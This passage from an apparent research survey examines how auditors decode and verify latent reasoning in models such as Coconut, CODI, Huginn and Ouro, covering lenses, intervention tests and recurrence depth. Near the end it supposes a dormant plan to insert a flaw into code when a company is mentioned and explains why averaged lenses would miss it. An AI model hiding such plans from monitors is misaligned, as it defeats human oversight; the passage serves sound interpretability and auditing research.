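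The search also misses traces. With GPT-2 as the base model, its success rate on correctly answered problems fell from 99% on two-step problems to 38% on five-step problems for Coconut, and from 85% to 20% for CODI. Dilgren and Wiegreffe attribute this to the models' limited capacity for longer traces, but their error analysis suggests that the method is also responsible. In one problem, the model skipped an intermediate sum by adding three numbers at once, which was valid but not on the list of known solutions. In another, it seemed to represent 30% as "30", whereas the gold trace had 30/100. They conclude that their figures are a lower bound on how interpretable the models are, but this would follow only if the search never matched a number by chance.

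### Proposing steps without a gold trace

An auditor usually has no gold trace, so the second algorithm, forward chaining, works without one. It treats the highest-ranked integer at each latent position as the result of a step, then lists every way to produce that result by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two or three available numbers. The numbers can come from the question, earlier results, or the top tokens one position earlier (two positions earlier in CODI).

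Most candidates will be wrong. If 15 numbers are available, there are 15×14×13×16 = 43,680 ways to write three of them in order with two operators in between, and many will give the same small result. The algorithm therefore tests each candidate by changing the prompt. It creates three versions of the question, each with a different value for a number the step depends on, and runs the model again. A check succeeds if the top integer at the same position changes to the result the candidate predicts for the new value. Finally, the algorithm assembles the trace by working backwards from the step that gives the model's answer, and counts the trace as verified only if every step in it is verified.

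Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran this on 460 of the 1,319 test problems. They excluded the others mainly because the logit lens reads one token at a time and a repeated number makes it unclear which occurrence to change. For Coconut on GPT-2, they verified a trace for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of its three checks, 84% when it had to pass two, and 67% when it had to pass all three.

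One of the paper's examples shows why passing a single check is too lenient a test. Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and the total number awarded is 10 times what they have together. At one position, the value decoded from CODI on Llama was 17, which could be 22−5 or 5+22−10. Changing 22 to 23 raised the decoded value to 18, as both candidates predict. Only the other two checks, which changed the 5 and the 10, ruled out 5+22−10.

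Suppose that a wrong candidate passes each check one time in three, as this one did, and that the checks are independent. It will pass at least one of three checks 70% of the time, at least two 26% of the time, and all three 4% of the time. If the algorithm tries five such candidates, there is still a 17% chance that at least one passes all three. But strict rules also reject correct steps. If a correct step passes each check 90% of the time, it passes all three only 73% of the time, and three correct steps in a row all pass 39% of the time. The 67% figure could therefore understate how often the trace is right, while the 93% figure probably includes some wrong steps.

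Verified traces were up to 62 percentage points less common for wrong answers than for right ones. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model skips steps when it goes wrong, and that an auditor could treat the lack of a verified trace as a warning sign. However, forward chaining considers only arithmetically correct steps. If a model calculates 10×3 as 32, that step is never a candidate, and any candidate that does give 32 describes a different calculation. Each check also requires the model to get an edited problem right, which is less likely on problems that are hard for it. Forward chaining is therefore weakest on calculation errors, although it can still find a misunderstanding such as 100+40 in Bailey's problem.

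The results also depend on the model. CODI's rates on GPT-2 and Llama differed by at most 8 points, but Coconut's were up to 49 points lower on Llama than on GPT-2. One likely reason is that Coconut on Llama settled on its answer, on average, after less than a quarter of its thoughts, so the later thoughts may contain few steps to find.

The method has limited use outside arithmetic because each step must be a fixed function from a small known set and depend on at least one number in the prompt. Logic puzzles don't qualify if every intermediate result is "true" or "false", and a plan to deceive the user would have no operands.

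### What should happen when 10 becomes 12

In Carmen's problem, suppose that a crossword takes 12 minutes instead of 10. The crossword time should change from 30 to 36, and the total and the answer from 70 to 76. The sudoku time should stay at 40, because it does not depend on the crosswords. Several other outcomes are possible, and they mean different things:

| Crossword time (was 30) | Sudoku time (was 40) | Total and answer (was 70) | Likely meaning |
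|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 40 | 76 | The readings change as the trace predicts |
| 30 | 40 | 76 | The model keeps the crossword time somewhere else, or the decoder is wrong |
| 36 | 40 | 70 | The model computes the new crossword time but does not use it |
| 34 | 40 | 74 | The model miscalculates, but the readings may be right |
| 36 | 48 | 84 | The 40 was 30+10, not 5×8 |

The model's miscalculation is easy to mistake for a decoder error. In the medals problem, changing the 5 to a 6 should have lowered the sum of Ali's and Izzy's medals from 39 to 38. The decoded sum rose to 40, which was incorrect but matched the model's answer of 400. An auditor should compare the readings with the model's answer as well as with the correct result.

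The last row shows why to check that the sudoku time stays the same. Dilgren and Wiegreffe change only numbers that the candidate step uses, so they do not test whether a value stays the same when it should. Without that test, a state that responds to almost any edit could pass.

Even if all the values match the predictions, the auditor has shown only that the states track the calculation. Changing the prompt affects every later state at once, so a copy of the crossword time that the model never uses would also change from 30 to 36.

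### Changing the state instead of the prompt

The auditor can test whether the model uses the copy by leaving the prompt at 10 and replacing the state that reads as 30 with one from a run where it reads as 36. If the model uses that state, the sudoku time should stay at 40 and the answer should change to 76.

In 2025, Cywiński and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on a CODI version of the 1-billion-parameter Llama. They used 20 problem templates with numbers from 1 to 10. In one, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, and each of the 8 members then recruits another 2. The intermediate values are 8 and 16, and the answer is 24. Using the logit lens, they found the first intermediate value at the third latent state and the second at the fifth. Dilgren and Wiegreffe relied on the Cywiński group's findings when they designed forward chaining.

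They then replaced single states with averages of the corresponding states from other problems. Accuracy did not change when the other problems had the same intermediate value. When they had a different value, accuracy clearly fell, but only for the third and fifth states. In a more specific test, they inserted an average state for a chosen second value and counted how often the model gave the answer implied by that value. It did so much more often than after a random replacement, but the rate was still not very high, which is understandable because the prompt still pointed to the original answer.

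To weaken the influence of the prompt, they averaged its hidden states over 50 versions of each problem, which removed the specific numbers but kept the structure. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring its original thoughts raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Thoughts from other problems with the same intermediate values worked equally well, but thoughts with different values did not help.

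These results are better evidence of a step than a successful forward-chaining check, because the edit changed a single state and the answer moved in the predicted direction. The two intermediate values seem to account for most of what the thoughts contribute on their own, but the thoughts alone gave only a little over a third of normal accuracy, so the reading leaves out a lot. The templates also made the task easier than a real audit, because the researchers knew there were exactly two intermediate results and where to find them.

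### What a successful intervention leaves open

An intervention can show that changing a state affected the answer, but not that the content the auditor read there was responsible, unless it includes controls such as equal values and random vectors. Aswal and colleagues mention a case in which Jacobian lens readings suggested that a model was using a certain strategy, but the corresponding directions did not have the causal effects that the strategy implied.

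The edited state may also be unlike anything the model produces by itself. For example, a state might contain two numbers that are always equal in ordinary use, either (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Replacing only the first number can give (−1, 1), which the rest of the network has never had to process. If the answer then changes as predicted, the edit may have activated a route the model does not normally use, and if it doesn't change, the unusual input may have prevented the normal computation.

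Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, tested whether this happens with three common methods. One moves a state along the average difference between two groups of states, another rebuilds the state from a learned dictionary of features (a sparse autoencoder), and the third replaces the part of the state that lies in a learned subspace. They measured the distance between edited and natural states by how far one set of points would have to move to match the other. For all three methods, edited states were farther from natural states than two samples of natural states were from each other, even when the interventions had the intended effect on the model's output.

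None of these experiments involved a latent-reasoning model, but the same problem could occur in one. Cywiński and colleagues inserted averages of several states, and an average can fall where no individual state does. Prompt edits largely avoid this problem because the model computes all its states itself. But they are less specific than inserted states, so it makes sense to use both kinds of edit and trust a reading more if the two agree.

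Several explanations can also fit the same intervention result. In the medals problem, forward chaining assembled a trace in which CODI first computes 22−5=17 and then 22+17=39. But 39 was already the top integer one position before 17 appeared. The algorithm ignored this earlier reading because it could not produce 39 from the numbers available at that point. The model might have computed 39 directly, for instance as 2×22−5, and obtained 17 separately. Changing the numbers in the question can't distinguish these two routes, because they give the same result for any pair of inputs. Distinguishing them would require changing the 17 in the model's hidden state and checking whether the later 39 changes too.

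### Decoders that can fit almost any account

Training a more flexible decoder can widen the search, but a decoder that is flexible enough can find steps the model never performed. Researchers usually express this problem in terms of causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a common language that should keep interpretability researchers from telling stories "completely divorced from the internal workings of the model". An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if one can match its variables to parts of the network's state so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part.

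Suppose a map φ translates a hidden state h into coordinates, some of which stand for the crossword time. The researcher takes those coordinates from a state h* in another run, keeps the others, and translates the result back:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(z^{*}_{\text{crossword}},\; z_{\text{rest}}\big), \qquad z = \phi(h),\quad z^{*} = \phi(h^{*})$$

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these exchanges after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. Most researchers require φ to be linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if φ can be any invertible function, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm. The proof's assumptions are fairly weak, mainly that different inputs lead to different hidden states and that the network can produce every possible output from those states.

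Carmen's problem shows why. If a state still contains the 10 and the 3 from the prompt, a powerful enough map can multiply them and output 30 as one of its coordinates. When the researcher changes that coordinate to 36, the map can translate it back into whatever state makes the network answer 76, so the exchange succeeds even though the map did the arithmetic.

Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice. One of their tasks was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Their non-linear maps reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100% on untrained language models with random weights. The maps could also fit the algorithm to trained models too small to solve the task. An intervention therefore doesn't protect against an overly flexible decoder if the same decoder translates the edit back into a hidden state.

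The logit lens is fairly safe in this respect, because it has nothing to train. But if auditors allow only simple decoders, they will miss whatever the model stores in a more complicated form, and there is good evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between these risks. They did find that the maps needed to fit the algorithm became simpler as training progressed, which suggests a practical control. A decoder of a given complexity should do much better on the trained model than on an untrained copy. If it does equally well on both, its readings are little evidence of what the model has learned.

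### Criteria for a valid thought

The tests described so far assess readings of latent thoughts, but Seddik and Fard (2026), in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, propose criteria for the thoughts themselves. They derive four properties from what developers of latent-reasoning methods claim, for example that a thought replaces written reasoning and compresses it. They prove that a set of thoughts meets their definition of validity if and only if it has all four properties.

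Causality means that a thought T can take the place of the written reasoning u without changing what the model goes on to write. To measure it, they compare the model's predictions for the following text in three situations: after the written reasoning, after the thought, and after neither. The share of the reasoning that the thought recovers is

$$R(T) = 1 - \frac{\text{KL}(T)}{\text{KL}(\varnothing)}$$

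where KL(T) is the divergence from the predictions after written reasoning when the thought replaces it, and KL(∅) is the divergence when nothing does. R is 1 for a perfect substitute, 0 for a thought that is no better than nothing, and negative for one that makes the predictions worse. The formula resembles the indirect effect in causal tracing, but it answers a different question. A thought could strongly influence the answer and still score badly because it leads to a different answer from the written reasoning.

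Minimality means that a thought keeps what the output needs and discards the rest of the question:

$$\min_T\; I(X;T) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(T;Y) \ge I_0$$

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. X is the question, Y is the output, and I₀ is the amount of information about the output that the thought must keep. If Carmen's problem also mentioned that her sister prefers chess, a minimal thought would omit that detail. Since no one can compute these quantities exactly, Seddik and Fard give the model the thought and measure how well it predicts the output and how well it restates the question.

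Thoughts are separable if questions whose answers differ in meaning produce distinguishable thoughts. The test applies a linear map to a thought and checks whether the result is closer to the model's answers to the question that produced the thought than to its answers to another question.

Stability requires that thoughts not depend on the wording of an answer and that they preserve the model's uncertainty about which answer to give. Seddik and Fard measure only the second. They sample eight outputs per question and test whether the thought reveals if the outputs differ in meaning.

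They tested three methods that need no latent training, using five models of 8 to 70 billion parameters and 23 difficult reasoning tasks. They also tested three trained methods, CODI, SIM-CoT and CoLaR, on GSM8k. SIM-CoT adds supervision of each thought, and CoLaR compresses the written reasoning into fewer latent steps. They ran CODI and SIM-CoT on GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter Llama.

| Method | Causality | Minimality | Separability | Stability |
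|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three methods without training | No | No | No | No |
| CODI | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| SIM-CoT | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| CoLaR | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The methods without training did especially badly on causality. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, Soft Thinking recovered between −2% and 3% of the written reasoning, depending on the number of latent steps, while random vectors recovered 12% to 22%. Feeding back the final hidden state as Coconut does, but without its training, recovered 16% with one step. A thought from a different question did equally well, so the benefit did not depend on the question. With 16 steps, the score fell to −215%.

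The standard for a "yes" is lower than it looks. A method passes on causality if its thoughts recover more than a random vector does and come closer to the written reasoning than to that vector, so it can pass with a large part of the reasoning missing. The failures on minimality are also hard to interpret, because researchers trained these models to use the thoughts together with the question, not to answer or restate the question from the thoughts alone. That may be why CODI recovers most of the reasoning when the question is present but little of the output when it is absent, much as in the experiments by Cywiński and colleagues.

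For an auditor, the most important limitation is that Seddik and Fard deliberately leave interpretability out of their definition. A thought could meet all four criteria and still be unreadable. The criteria are more useful for ruling thoughts out. If a thought from another question works equally well, for example, an auditor has no reason to search the original thought for reasoning steps. Wrong answers also had lower scores on all the measures, but an auditor can't tell from the scores what went wrong in any particular case. Supervising each thought did not help with causality, as SIM-CoT's advantage over the controls was smaller than CODI's.

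### A checklist for accepting a reading

The steps below start with the tests that can end an audit early. Cywiński and colleagues come closest to completing the full sequence, but only on fixed templates and with one small model.

1. Check that the answer depends on the states. Replace them with states from another problem instead of deleting them or setting them to zero. If the answer rarely changes, do not interpret the readings as steps.
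2. Choose the decoder, the positions and the pass mark before looking at the test problems. Run the same decoder on a matched control and on an untrained copy of the model. If it finds as many steps there, reject the reading.
3. List other steps that would produce the same decoded value, and choose edits for which they predict different results. For 17 in the medals problem, changing the 10 is more informative than changing the 22.
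4. Edit the prompt. The values that depend on the edited number should change to the predicted results and the others should stay the same. Compare failures with the model's actual answer to separate its mistakes from the decoder's.
5. Edit the state and leave the prompt alone. A state with the same value should make no difference, a state with a different value should lead to the predicted answer, and a random vector should not. Editing one step should also change the later steps that are supposed to use it.
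6. Measure how far the edited states are from natural ones, using the distance between two samples of natural states as the baseline. If they are much farther away, repeat the test with states from real runs before drawing conclusions.
7. Test whether the decoded steps are enough. Remove the specific numbers from the prompt's hidden states, insert thoughts that share only the decoded values, and see how much of the normal accuracy returns. Report the rest as unread.
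8. Report success rates separately for right and wrong answers, and say how many problems the method could not handle. A rate of 93% on correct answers within a subset of 460 problems says nothing about the other 859.

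## Reading every pass when recurrence depth varies

Researchers who extract traces from Coconut and CODI usually know in advance that there are six thoughts to read. In recurrent-depth models, the number of passes can vary. Users of Huginn choose how many times the core runs, and *Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports results for the same copy of the model at 8, 16, 32 and 64 recurrences, or 36 to 260 layer applications per token. In Ouro, a gate can stop the computation after a different number of loops for each token.

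A decoder that works at one depth can fail at another. If the model stops early, the decoder may depend on a later state that the model never computes. If the model runs longer, it may change its answer in a recurrence that the decoder doesn't cover. BlueDot Impact's *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, a 30-hour project, has an example of the second problem. When Huginn computed 732+359=1091 with 32 recurrences, its most likely third digit was still 0 after recurrence 22 and changed to the correct 9 after recurrence 23. An auditor whose decoder covered only the first 16 recurrences would have seen the error but not the correction.

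### Two decoders that disagree

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu and colleagues ran Huginn with 16 recurrences on small arithmetic problems such as (9+8)×2 and had it answer without writing out steps. They decoded the state after every layer with the logit lens and with a coda lens, which passes the state through Huginn's two-layer coda before applying the output layer.

Which decoder worked depended on the layer. With the logit lens, many of the top tokens were numbers at the first three core layers, but almost none were at the fourth. For one fourth-layer state, the logit lens gave "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens gave the digits 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. At the first layer, the logit lens gave mostly numbers, while the coda lens gave general words such as "answer" and "clarification".

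The coda lens probably fails at the first layers because the coda was trained only on the output of the fourth layer. At the fourth layer, the lens computes exactly what the model would output if it stopped there. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) also notes that, in looped models generally, using the model's own output path to read the end of a pass requires no approximation. This works at any recurrence depth, but it shows only the next token, not the steps that led to it.

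The logit lens's failure at the fourth layer is harder to explain. Wang and Reid also ran Huginn with 16 recurrences, and in their data the logit lens gave the model's actual next token the most probability at the fourth layer of each recurrence. They averaged over answers to chat prompts rather than arithmetic problems, but neither paper explains why the results differ.

To look for reasoning steps, Lu and colleagues selected 67 problems that Huginn had solved and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. If the model worked in order, the intermediate result should have become likely first. Instead, both rose quickly in the first few recurrences, with the final answer ahead. In most problems, the intermediate result then overtook the final answer at around recurrence 6. The researchers leave this reversal for later work.

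This is only weak evidence against latent steps. The comparison used only one layer per recurrence, so two steps within the same recurrence would have looked simultaneous. Huginn may also do little latent reasoning on these tasks. It solved only 19% of the small arithmetic problems, and on GSM8k without written steps its accuracy was 3.1% with 4 recurrences, 4.9% with 32 and 4.6% with 256. With written steps, it reached at least 24.9%.

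### Why one lens for the final state fails

Wang and Reid call their separate numbering of layer applications virtual unrolling. Counting from 0, layer i of Ouro's loop k and core layer i of Huginn's recurrence k become

$$v_{\text{Ouro}} = 48k + i, \qquad v_{\text{Huginn}} = 2 + 4k + i$$

so the second core layer in Huginn's recurrence 7 has the number 2 + 28 + 1 = 31. Without this numbering, a standard recording tool overwrites each pass with the next and keeps only the last. Other mistakes are just as easy to miss. Huginn's code can run its recurrences without tracking gradients, for example, which makes every Jacobian through them zero without raising an error. The model also starts from new random noise on each run, so Wang and Reid had to fix the random seed.

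They first fitted a single lens with the final state as its target, as one would for a conventional model. On Ouro, it showed punctuation throughout the first three loops. On Huginn, it could read only the last two or so recurrences.

The lens fails at long range because it is an average. On any one prompt, a small change to an early state affects the final state, but the direction of the effect varies across prompts, so the effects cancel out when averaged. Wang and Reid measured the size of the average effect on a scale where a map that leaves its input unchanged scores 1. In Ouro, it was 1.24 one layer before the target and between 0.13 and 0.3 at distances of more than one loop. In Huginn, it fell below 0.06 within four or five recurrences. Yan and colleagues found that error also grows with distance in a conventional model, so looping is not the only cause.

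Huginn's early states probably still influence the later ones, in ways an average doesn't capture. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) reports a noise ratio of 0.892 per recurrence for Huginn, which suggests that a random disturbance shrinks by about a tenth with each one. At that rate, 80% of it would remain after two recurrences and 16% after sixteen.

Wang and Reid therefore fitted several lenses to Huginn, each with a different target, and tested them on the prompt "Fact: The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", whose answer is Tokyo.

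| Target of the lens | Recurrences at which "Tokyo" ranked first (0 to 15) |
|---|---|
| State after 4 recurrences | 2 and 3 |
| State after 8 recurrences | 7 |
| State after 12 recurrences | 10 and 11 |
| Output of the coda, after all 16 | 14 and 15 |

Each lens can read only the last one or two recurrences before its target. An auditor using only one lens might conclude that Tokyo first appeared at recurrence 14, although it was there from recurrence 2.

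### Covering 16 recurrences without creating a false trend

Four lenses with a window of two recurrences do not cover about half of the 16 recurrences. Wang and Reid added twelve more lenses to put a target at the end of every recurrence. In their numbering, the first 15 recurrences end at layers 5, 9, 13 and so on up to 61. The sixteenth lens targets the coda's output and also covers the last recurrence. With all 16 lenses, every state is within about one recurrence of its target.

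With eight lenses, which might have been enough to reach every state, the distance to the target would have differed between neighbouring recurrences, and unequal distances can look like changes in the model. This had already happened with the four lenses. The researchers asked Huginn what the largest land animal eats and counted how often certain related words were among the eight most likely tokens. They found 638 occurrences, with none in 32 of the layers. The count rose steadily with depth, which made it look as though relevant concepts were gradually building up in the model.

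With all sixteen lenses, there were 1,622 occurrences, and no layer was empty. The windows in the middle of the computation had between 86 and 108 each, with no steady rise. The only exceptions were the first window, which had far fewer (21), and the coda, which had far more (343). The earlier trend appeared because the later states happened to be closer to their targets.

Fitting a lens for every recurrence may not be necessary. Wang and Reid conclude that one recurrence's lens can serve for all of them, since the lenses for the 8th and 12th recurrences are almost identical (cosine similarity 0.9991). The lens still has to line up with the right layer. When they compared lenses misaligned by one whole recurrence, the similarity dropped to 0.43. In Ouro, lenses for different loops had an average similarity of 0.885 at matching distances, so reusing them would introduce more error.

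At 64 recurrences, a full set would be 64 lenses for 260 layer applications. An auditor could fit all of them, or fit one for the core and one for the coda and reuse the core lens 63 times. Nobody has shown that either approach works. Wang and Reid compared only two of Huginn's recurrences this closely, both well away from the random start. They list a systematic test of other recurrence counts as future work. They fitted their lenses at 16 recurrences, half the average in Huginn's training, so even the model's usual depth is partly untested.

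### Where the state settles and where it drifts

There is some reason to expect the lenses to carry over to greater depths in Huginn. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped models for 128 recurrences on GSM8k problems and measured how far each state was from its final value. In Huginn, Parcae and a Llama converted into a looped model, the states quickly stopped changing from one recurrence to the next. Each layer converged to its own state, so the computation repeated the same cycle. The states of the fourth model, the 1.4-billion-parameter version of Ouro, kept drifting.

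This could explain why Huginn's lenses are so similar. A layer's Jacobian depends on the state the layer receives, so if that state is almost the same in every recurrence, the Jacobian will be too.

Blayney and colleagues trace much of this stability to the fact that these models add the input again on every pass. They write the update as

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B e + \mathcal{R}(x_t, e)$$

where x is the state, e is the input, A and B are matrices, and 𝓡 contains everything non-linear. Leaving 𝓡 aside, the process settles only if the spectral radius of A is below 1. This number describes how much repeated multiplication by A stretches or shrinks a vector in the long run. If A simply halves every vector, the difference between two starting states falls to about a thousandth after ten passes. If A leaves vectors unchanged, the difference remains. The converted Llama has a spectral radius of 0.48.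 The formula doesn't strictly apply to Huginn or Ouro, because both also rescale the state.

To test the effect of stability alone, the researchers trained small versions of Parcae with at most 16 recurrences and set the spectral radius by hand. With a radius of 0.25, the model behaved consistently up to 128 recurrences. At 1.0, its state kept growing, its attention patterns drifted, and its predictions got worse beyond the depths used in training. Ouro's attention patterns also drifted at later loops, so an auditor should not use lenses from its four trained loops on a fifth or sixth.

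The later recurrences are worth reading even after the state has settled, because the answer can still change. Olszowiec and colleagues counted a token as settled if its last steps were less than a quarter of the size of its first ones. In Huginn, 98% to 100% of tokens met this standard within 16 recurrences, yet the most likely next token changed 1.4 to 1.7 times along the way. When two candidates are close in probability, a small change in the state can reverse their order.

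Average performance can hide such cases. *Beyond Depth Truncation* reports that halving Huginn's depth raises its prediction error by a negligible 0.0018 nats on average, but an occasional digit could still change at recurrence 23.

### When the model decides how long to run

On ordinary text, Wang and Reid measured average stopping probabilities of 0.03, 0.14, 0.34 and 0.49 for Ouro's four loops. For a token with exactly these values, the cumulative probability is 0.03, 0.17, 0.51 and 1. If the operator sets the threshold at 0.5, the model stops after the third loop, and at 0.6 it runs all four. A lens for the end of the fourth loop would describe a state that exists only at the 0.6 setting. An auditor with a separate lens for each loop can use the one for the loop where the model stopped.

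Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, point out that a learned gate decides when to stop and also shapes the states, because it weights the training loss for each loop. Training with a different gate therefore produces different states, and the auditor would have to fit the lenses again. Changing the stopping rule after training leaves a token's states unchanged up to the point where it stops, so the existing lenses stay valid for those states.

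Operators may have good reason to change the stopping rule afterwards. Popescu and colleagues trained small looped models on modular arithmetic with fixed weights for each loop instead of a learned gate. They then stopped each run when the model seemed confident enough, for instance when its top answer passed a certain probability. This often worked at least as well as a learned gate. In the released Ouro models, the built-in gate was competitive with such rules but not always the best.

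Early stopping could still cause problems for the lenses because it may change the states of later tokens. Those tokens use the states of earlier ones through attention, but a token that stopped after two loops has no states from the third and fourth, so the model has to use something else in their place. Wang and Reid fitted their lenses with the same number of passes at every position. Olszowiec and colleagues also switched off early stopping and left its effects to future work.

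Many of the passes seem to have little effect on which words the model outputs. When Olszowiec and colleagues read eight looped models after every pass, 76% to 89% of the answer tokens in the Ouro, Parcae and Rec-OLMo models were already final after the first pass. In Huginn, 33% were final after the first pass, and reaching 90% took 8 to 11 of the 16 passes. These figures come from free-running text, in which many tokens are easy to predict, so they are weak evidence of how soon a model solves a problem. In the Ouro, Parcae and Rec-OLMo models, 73% to 88% of the total change in the output probabilities came after the token was final.

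Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, explain how the scores can keep changing while the answer stays the same. Suppose three answers have scores of 5, 4 and 1. If the third gains 2 points, the first still leads, but if the second gains 2, it wins. Luo and Yu compared two ways of telling when an answer is safe from later changes. The first uses only the size of the changes, and the second also takes into account which answers gain. In Huginn and the smaller Ouro, the second method showed that the answer was safe earlier, by 22% to 34% of the total depth. However, both methods need the final scores, so an auditor can't use them to decide during a run when to stop reading.

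An answer that no longer changes may also be wrong. Olszowiec and colleagues found that for 3% to 11% of the tokens in their prompts, an earlier pass predicted the correct next token but the last pass did not. Reading only the last pass would miss these correct predictions.

### Edits that later passes undo

To check a reading by intervention, an auditor has to know how many passes to edit. Wang and Reid tested this with prompts that require an intermediate concept, such as a country. They measured how strongly the hidden state pointed towards that concept, shifted the same amount to a different concept, and checked whether the answer changed to match. In Ouro, the number of successful changes depended on which loops they edited:

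| Loops edited | Countries (of 48) | Months (of 48) | Animals (of 48) | Numbers (of 48) | Total (of 192) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 33 | 16 | 24 | 0 | 73 (38%) |
| 2 only | 31 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 40 (21%) |
| 4 only | 30 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 48 (25%) |

Editing only the third loop succeeded in 29% of cases. Wang and Reid's conclusion that an edit must span all remaining loops holds for months and animals, but for countries, editing a single loop worked almost as well as editing all three. They suggest that countries are easier because the directions for different countries are more distinct.

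Edits to a single loop failed for two reasons. When an edit to only the second loop failed, the new answer typically reached rank 7 by the end of that loop but fell back to rank 44 by the fourth, while the original answer returned to first place. The later loops had apparently worked out the original answer again. When the researchers edited only the fourth loop, the original answer was already in first place and the edit came too late to displace it. Doubling the strength of the edits across all three loops reduced the success rate to 7%.

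In Huginn, editing the last window alone changed 25 of 192 answers, as many as editing the windows of the last three of the researchers' four original lenses, with the same number in each category. Editing only the second-to-last window changed 5. Huginn's success rate is hard to compare with Ouro's because Huginn answered only 44% of the original questions correctly.

Removing concepts instead of exchanging them gave similar results. The test counted how many correct answers stayed correct after removing either the direction of one relevant concept or the ten directions that best described each state.

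| Where the directions were removed | Ouro: one | Ouro: ten | Huginn: one | Huginn: ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second loop / second-to-last window | 42 of 42 | 6 of 42 | 28 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| Last loop / last window | 32 of 42 | 0 of 42 | 17 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| All edited loops or windows | 30 of 42 | 0 of 42 | 17 of 28 | 1 of 28 |
| All of them, unrelated words instead | 42 of 42 | 37 of 42 | 28 of 28 | 26 of 28 |

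An auditor who removed only one direction from Ouro's second loop could therefore wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use that loop's content. In Huginn, even the wider removal had almost no effect in the second-to-last window. A better way to test a reading from an early recurrence would be to check whether the edit changes the content decoded at the next recurrence, rather than waiting for the final answer.

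Adding a new concept is a poor test of a lens direction in Huginn, because a failure doesn't mean that the direction is wrong. When Wang and Reid replaced a word the model was about to say with another, the new word appeared among its top five in 124 of 126 cases. But when they inserted a concept unrelated to what the model was doing and asked it what it was thinking of, none of the 97 concepts they tried came close to being named. In Ouro, 31% of concepts inserted this way became the top answer.

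### Huginn works out its content again and again

Early edits to Huginn's state probably fade because the core receives the input again on every pass and can use it to restore what the edit removed. The answer "Tokyo" stays readable for many passes, which could mean that the state stores it or that each pass recomputes it. Wang and Reid distinguished these possibilities by changing the input partway through a run while leaving the state unchanged.

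When they weakened the input to a quarter of its normal strength or less, none of eight prompts produced the usual next token, even if the change affected only the last four of sixteen recurrences. When they removed the input from recurrence 8 onwards, the correct answer fell from a median rank of 11 to 2,749 within one recurrence and then to about 40,000, which is no better than chance. A stored answer should have survived longer. However, Huginn never ran without its input during training, so the core may have stopped working properly.

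The second experiment avoids this problem because it swaps one normal input for another. Wang and Reid used three pairs of prompts that differed in one word, and switched from one prompt to the other during the run. In all 30 versions of the test, Huginn gave the answer to the new prompt, even when only four recurrences remained. The old answer faded within about two recurrences, and the new one ranked close to first within about four.

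Noise experiments by Olszowiec and colleagues fit this account. They added random noise to the loop's starting state at the last position of the prompt. In Huginn and other models that receive the input again on every pass, noise fifty times as large as the state left the rates of refusals and broken answers roughly unchanged. In Ouro, which receives the prompt only at the start, noise four times as large as the state made the answers broken or unrelated to the prompt.

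For simple facts, then, the last few recurrences in Huginn can be enough to produce the answer, and an auditor who can't read every recurrence should start with those. Three pairs of prompts are too few to show that this holds for harder problems. If a calculation needs more than four recurrences, later ones would depend on results from earlier ones, and an auditor who read only the last few would miss how the model obtained those results.

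### Content that the lens cannot see

Even a complete set of lenses recovers only part of what the hidden states contain. Wang and Reid gave the models lists of words to keep in mind and counted how many could be found in the states. The average was 2.4 words in Ouro, 1.8 in Huginn and 0.7 in the much larger Qwen3.6-27B, compared with about 25 in the original study of the Jacobian lens. Reading the same states with the same lenses in a different way roughly doubled or tripled the counts, so the counts reflect the decoding method more than the models' memory.

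In another test, Wang and Reid asked each model to think of an example from a named category without saying it. The lens found the expected concept no more often than unrelated ones. The models may not have been thinking of it, but Wang and Reid point out that the lens could not have determined whether they were. A Jacobian measures how a state influences its target, so content that the model holds but does not currently use would come out as roughly zero.

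This explanation is slightly too broad. After fitting, the lens is a fixed matrix that treats a direction the same way whether or not the model is using it on the current prompt. That treatment depends on whether the direction influenced the target on average across the 1,000 Wikipedia passages used to fit the lens. A word that the model stores without using would still be visible if the model stored it in the same direction as when it is about to use that word. The lens would miss content that the model stores differently when not using it, or that matters only in rare circumstances.

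A dormant plan could be hidden for either reason. Suppose a model intends to insert a flaw into a program, but only if the user mentions a certain company. If the direction for this plan has its full effect on the target in one passage out of 1,000 and no effect in the others, its average effect is a thousandth of the full effect, and the lens will show almost nothing. Using a lens for every recurrence would not help, because all the lenses come from the same kind of average.

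The auditor could fit the lens on prompts that mention the company, but would first have to suspect that the company matters. A linear probe might find the idle plan, but it would need labelled examples of states with and without the plan.

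## How the cost grows with the length of reasoning

The experiments so far mostly use short problems, which the models answer in a few words or sentences. A model that reasons at length produces many more hidden states, and an auditor pays for them in three ways. They fit a decoder once, apply it to every state they want to read, and rerun the model to test the readings:

$$C = C_{\text{fit}} + S\,C_{\text{read}} + V\,C_{\text{run}}$$

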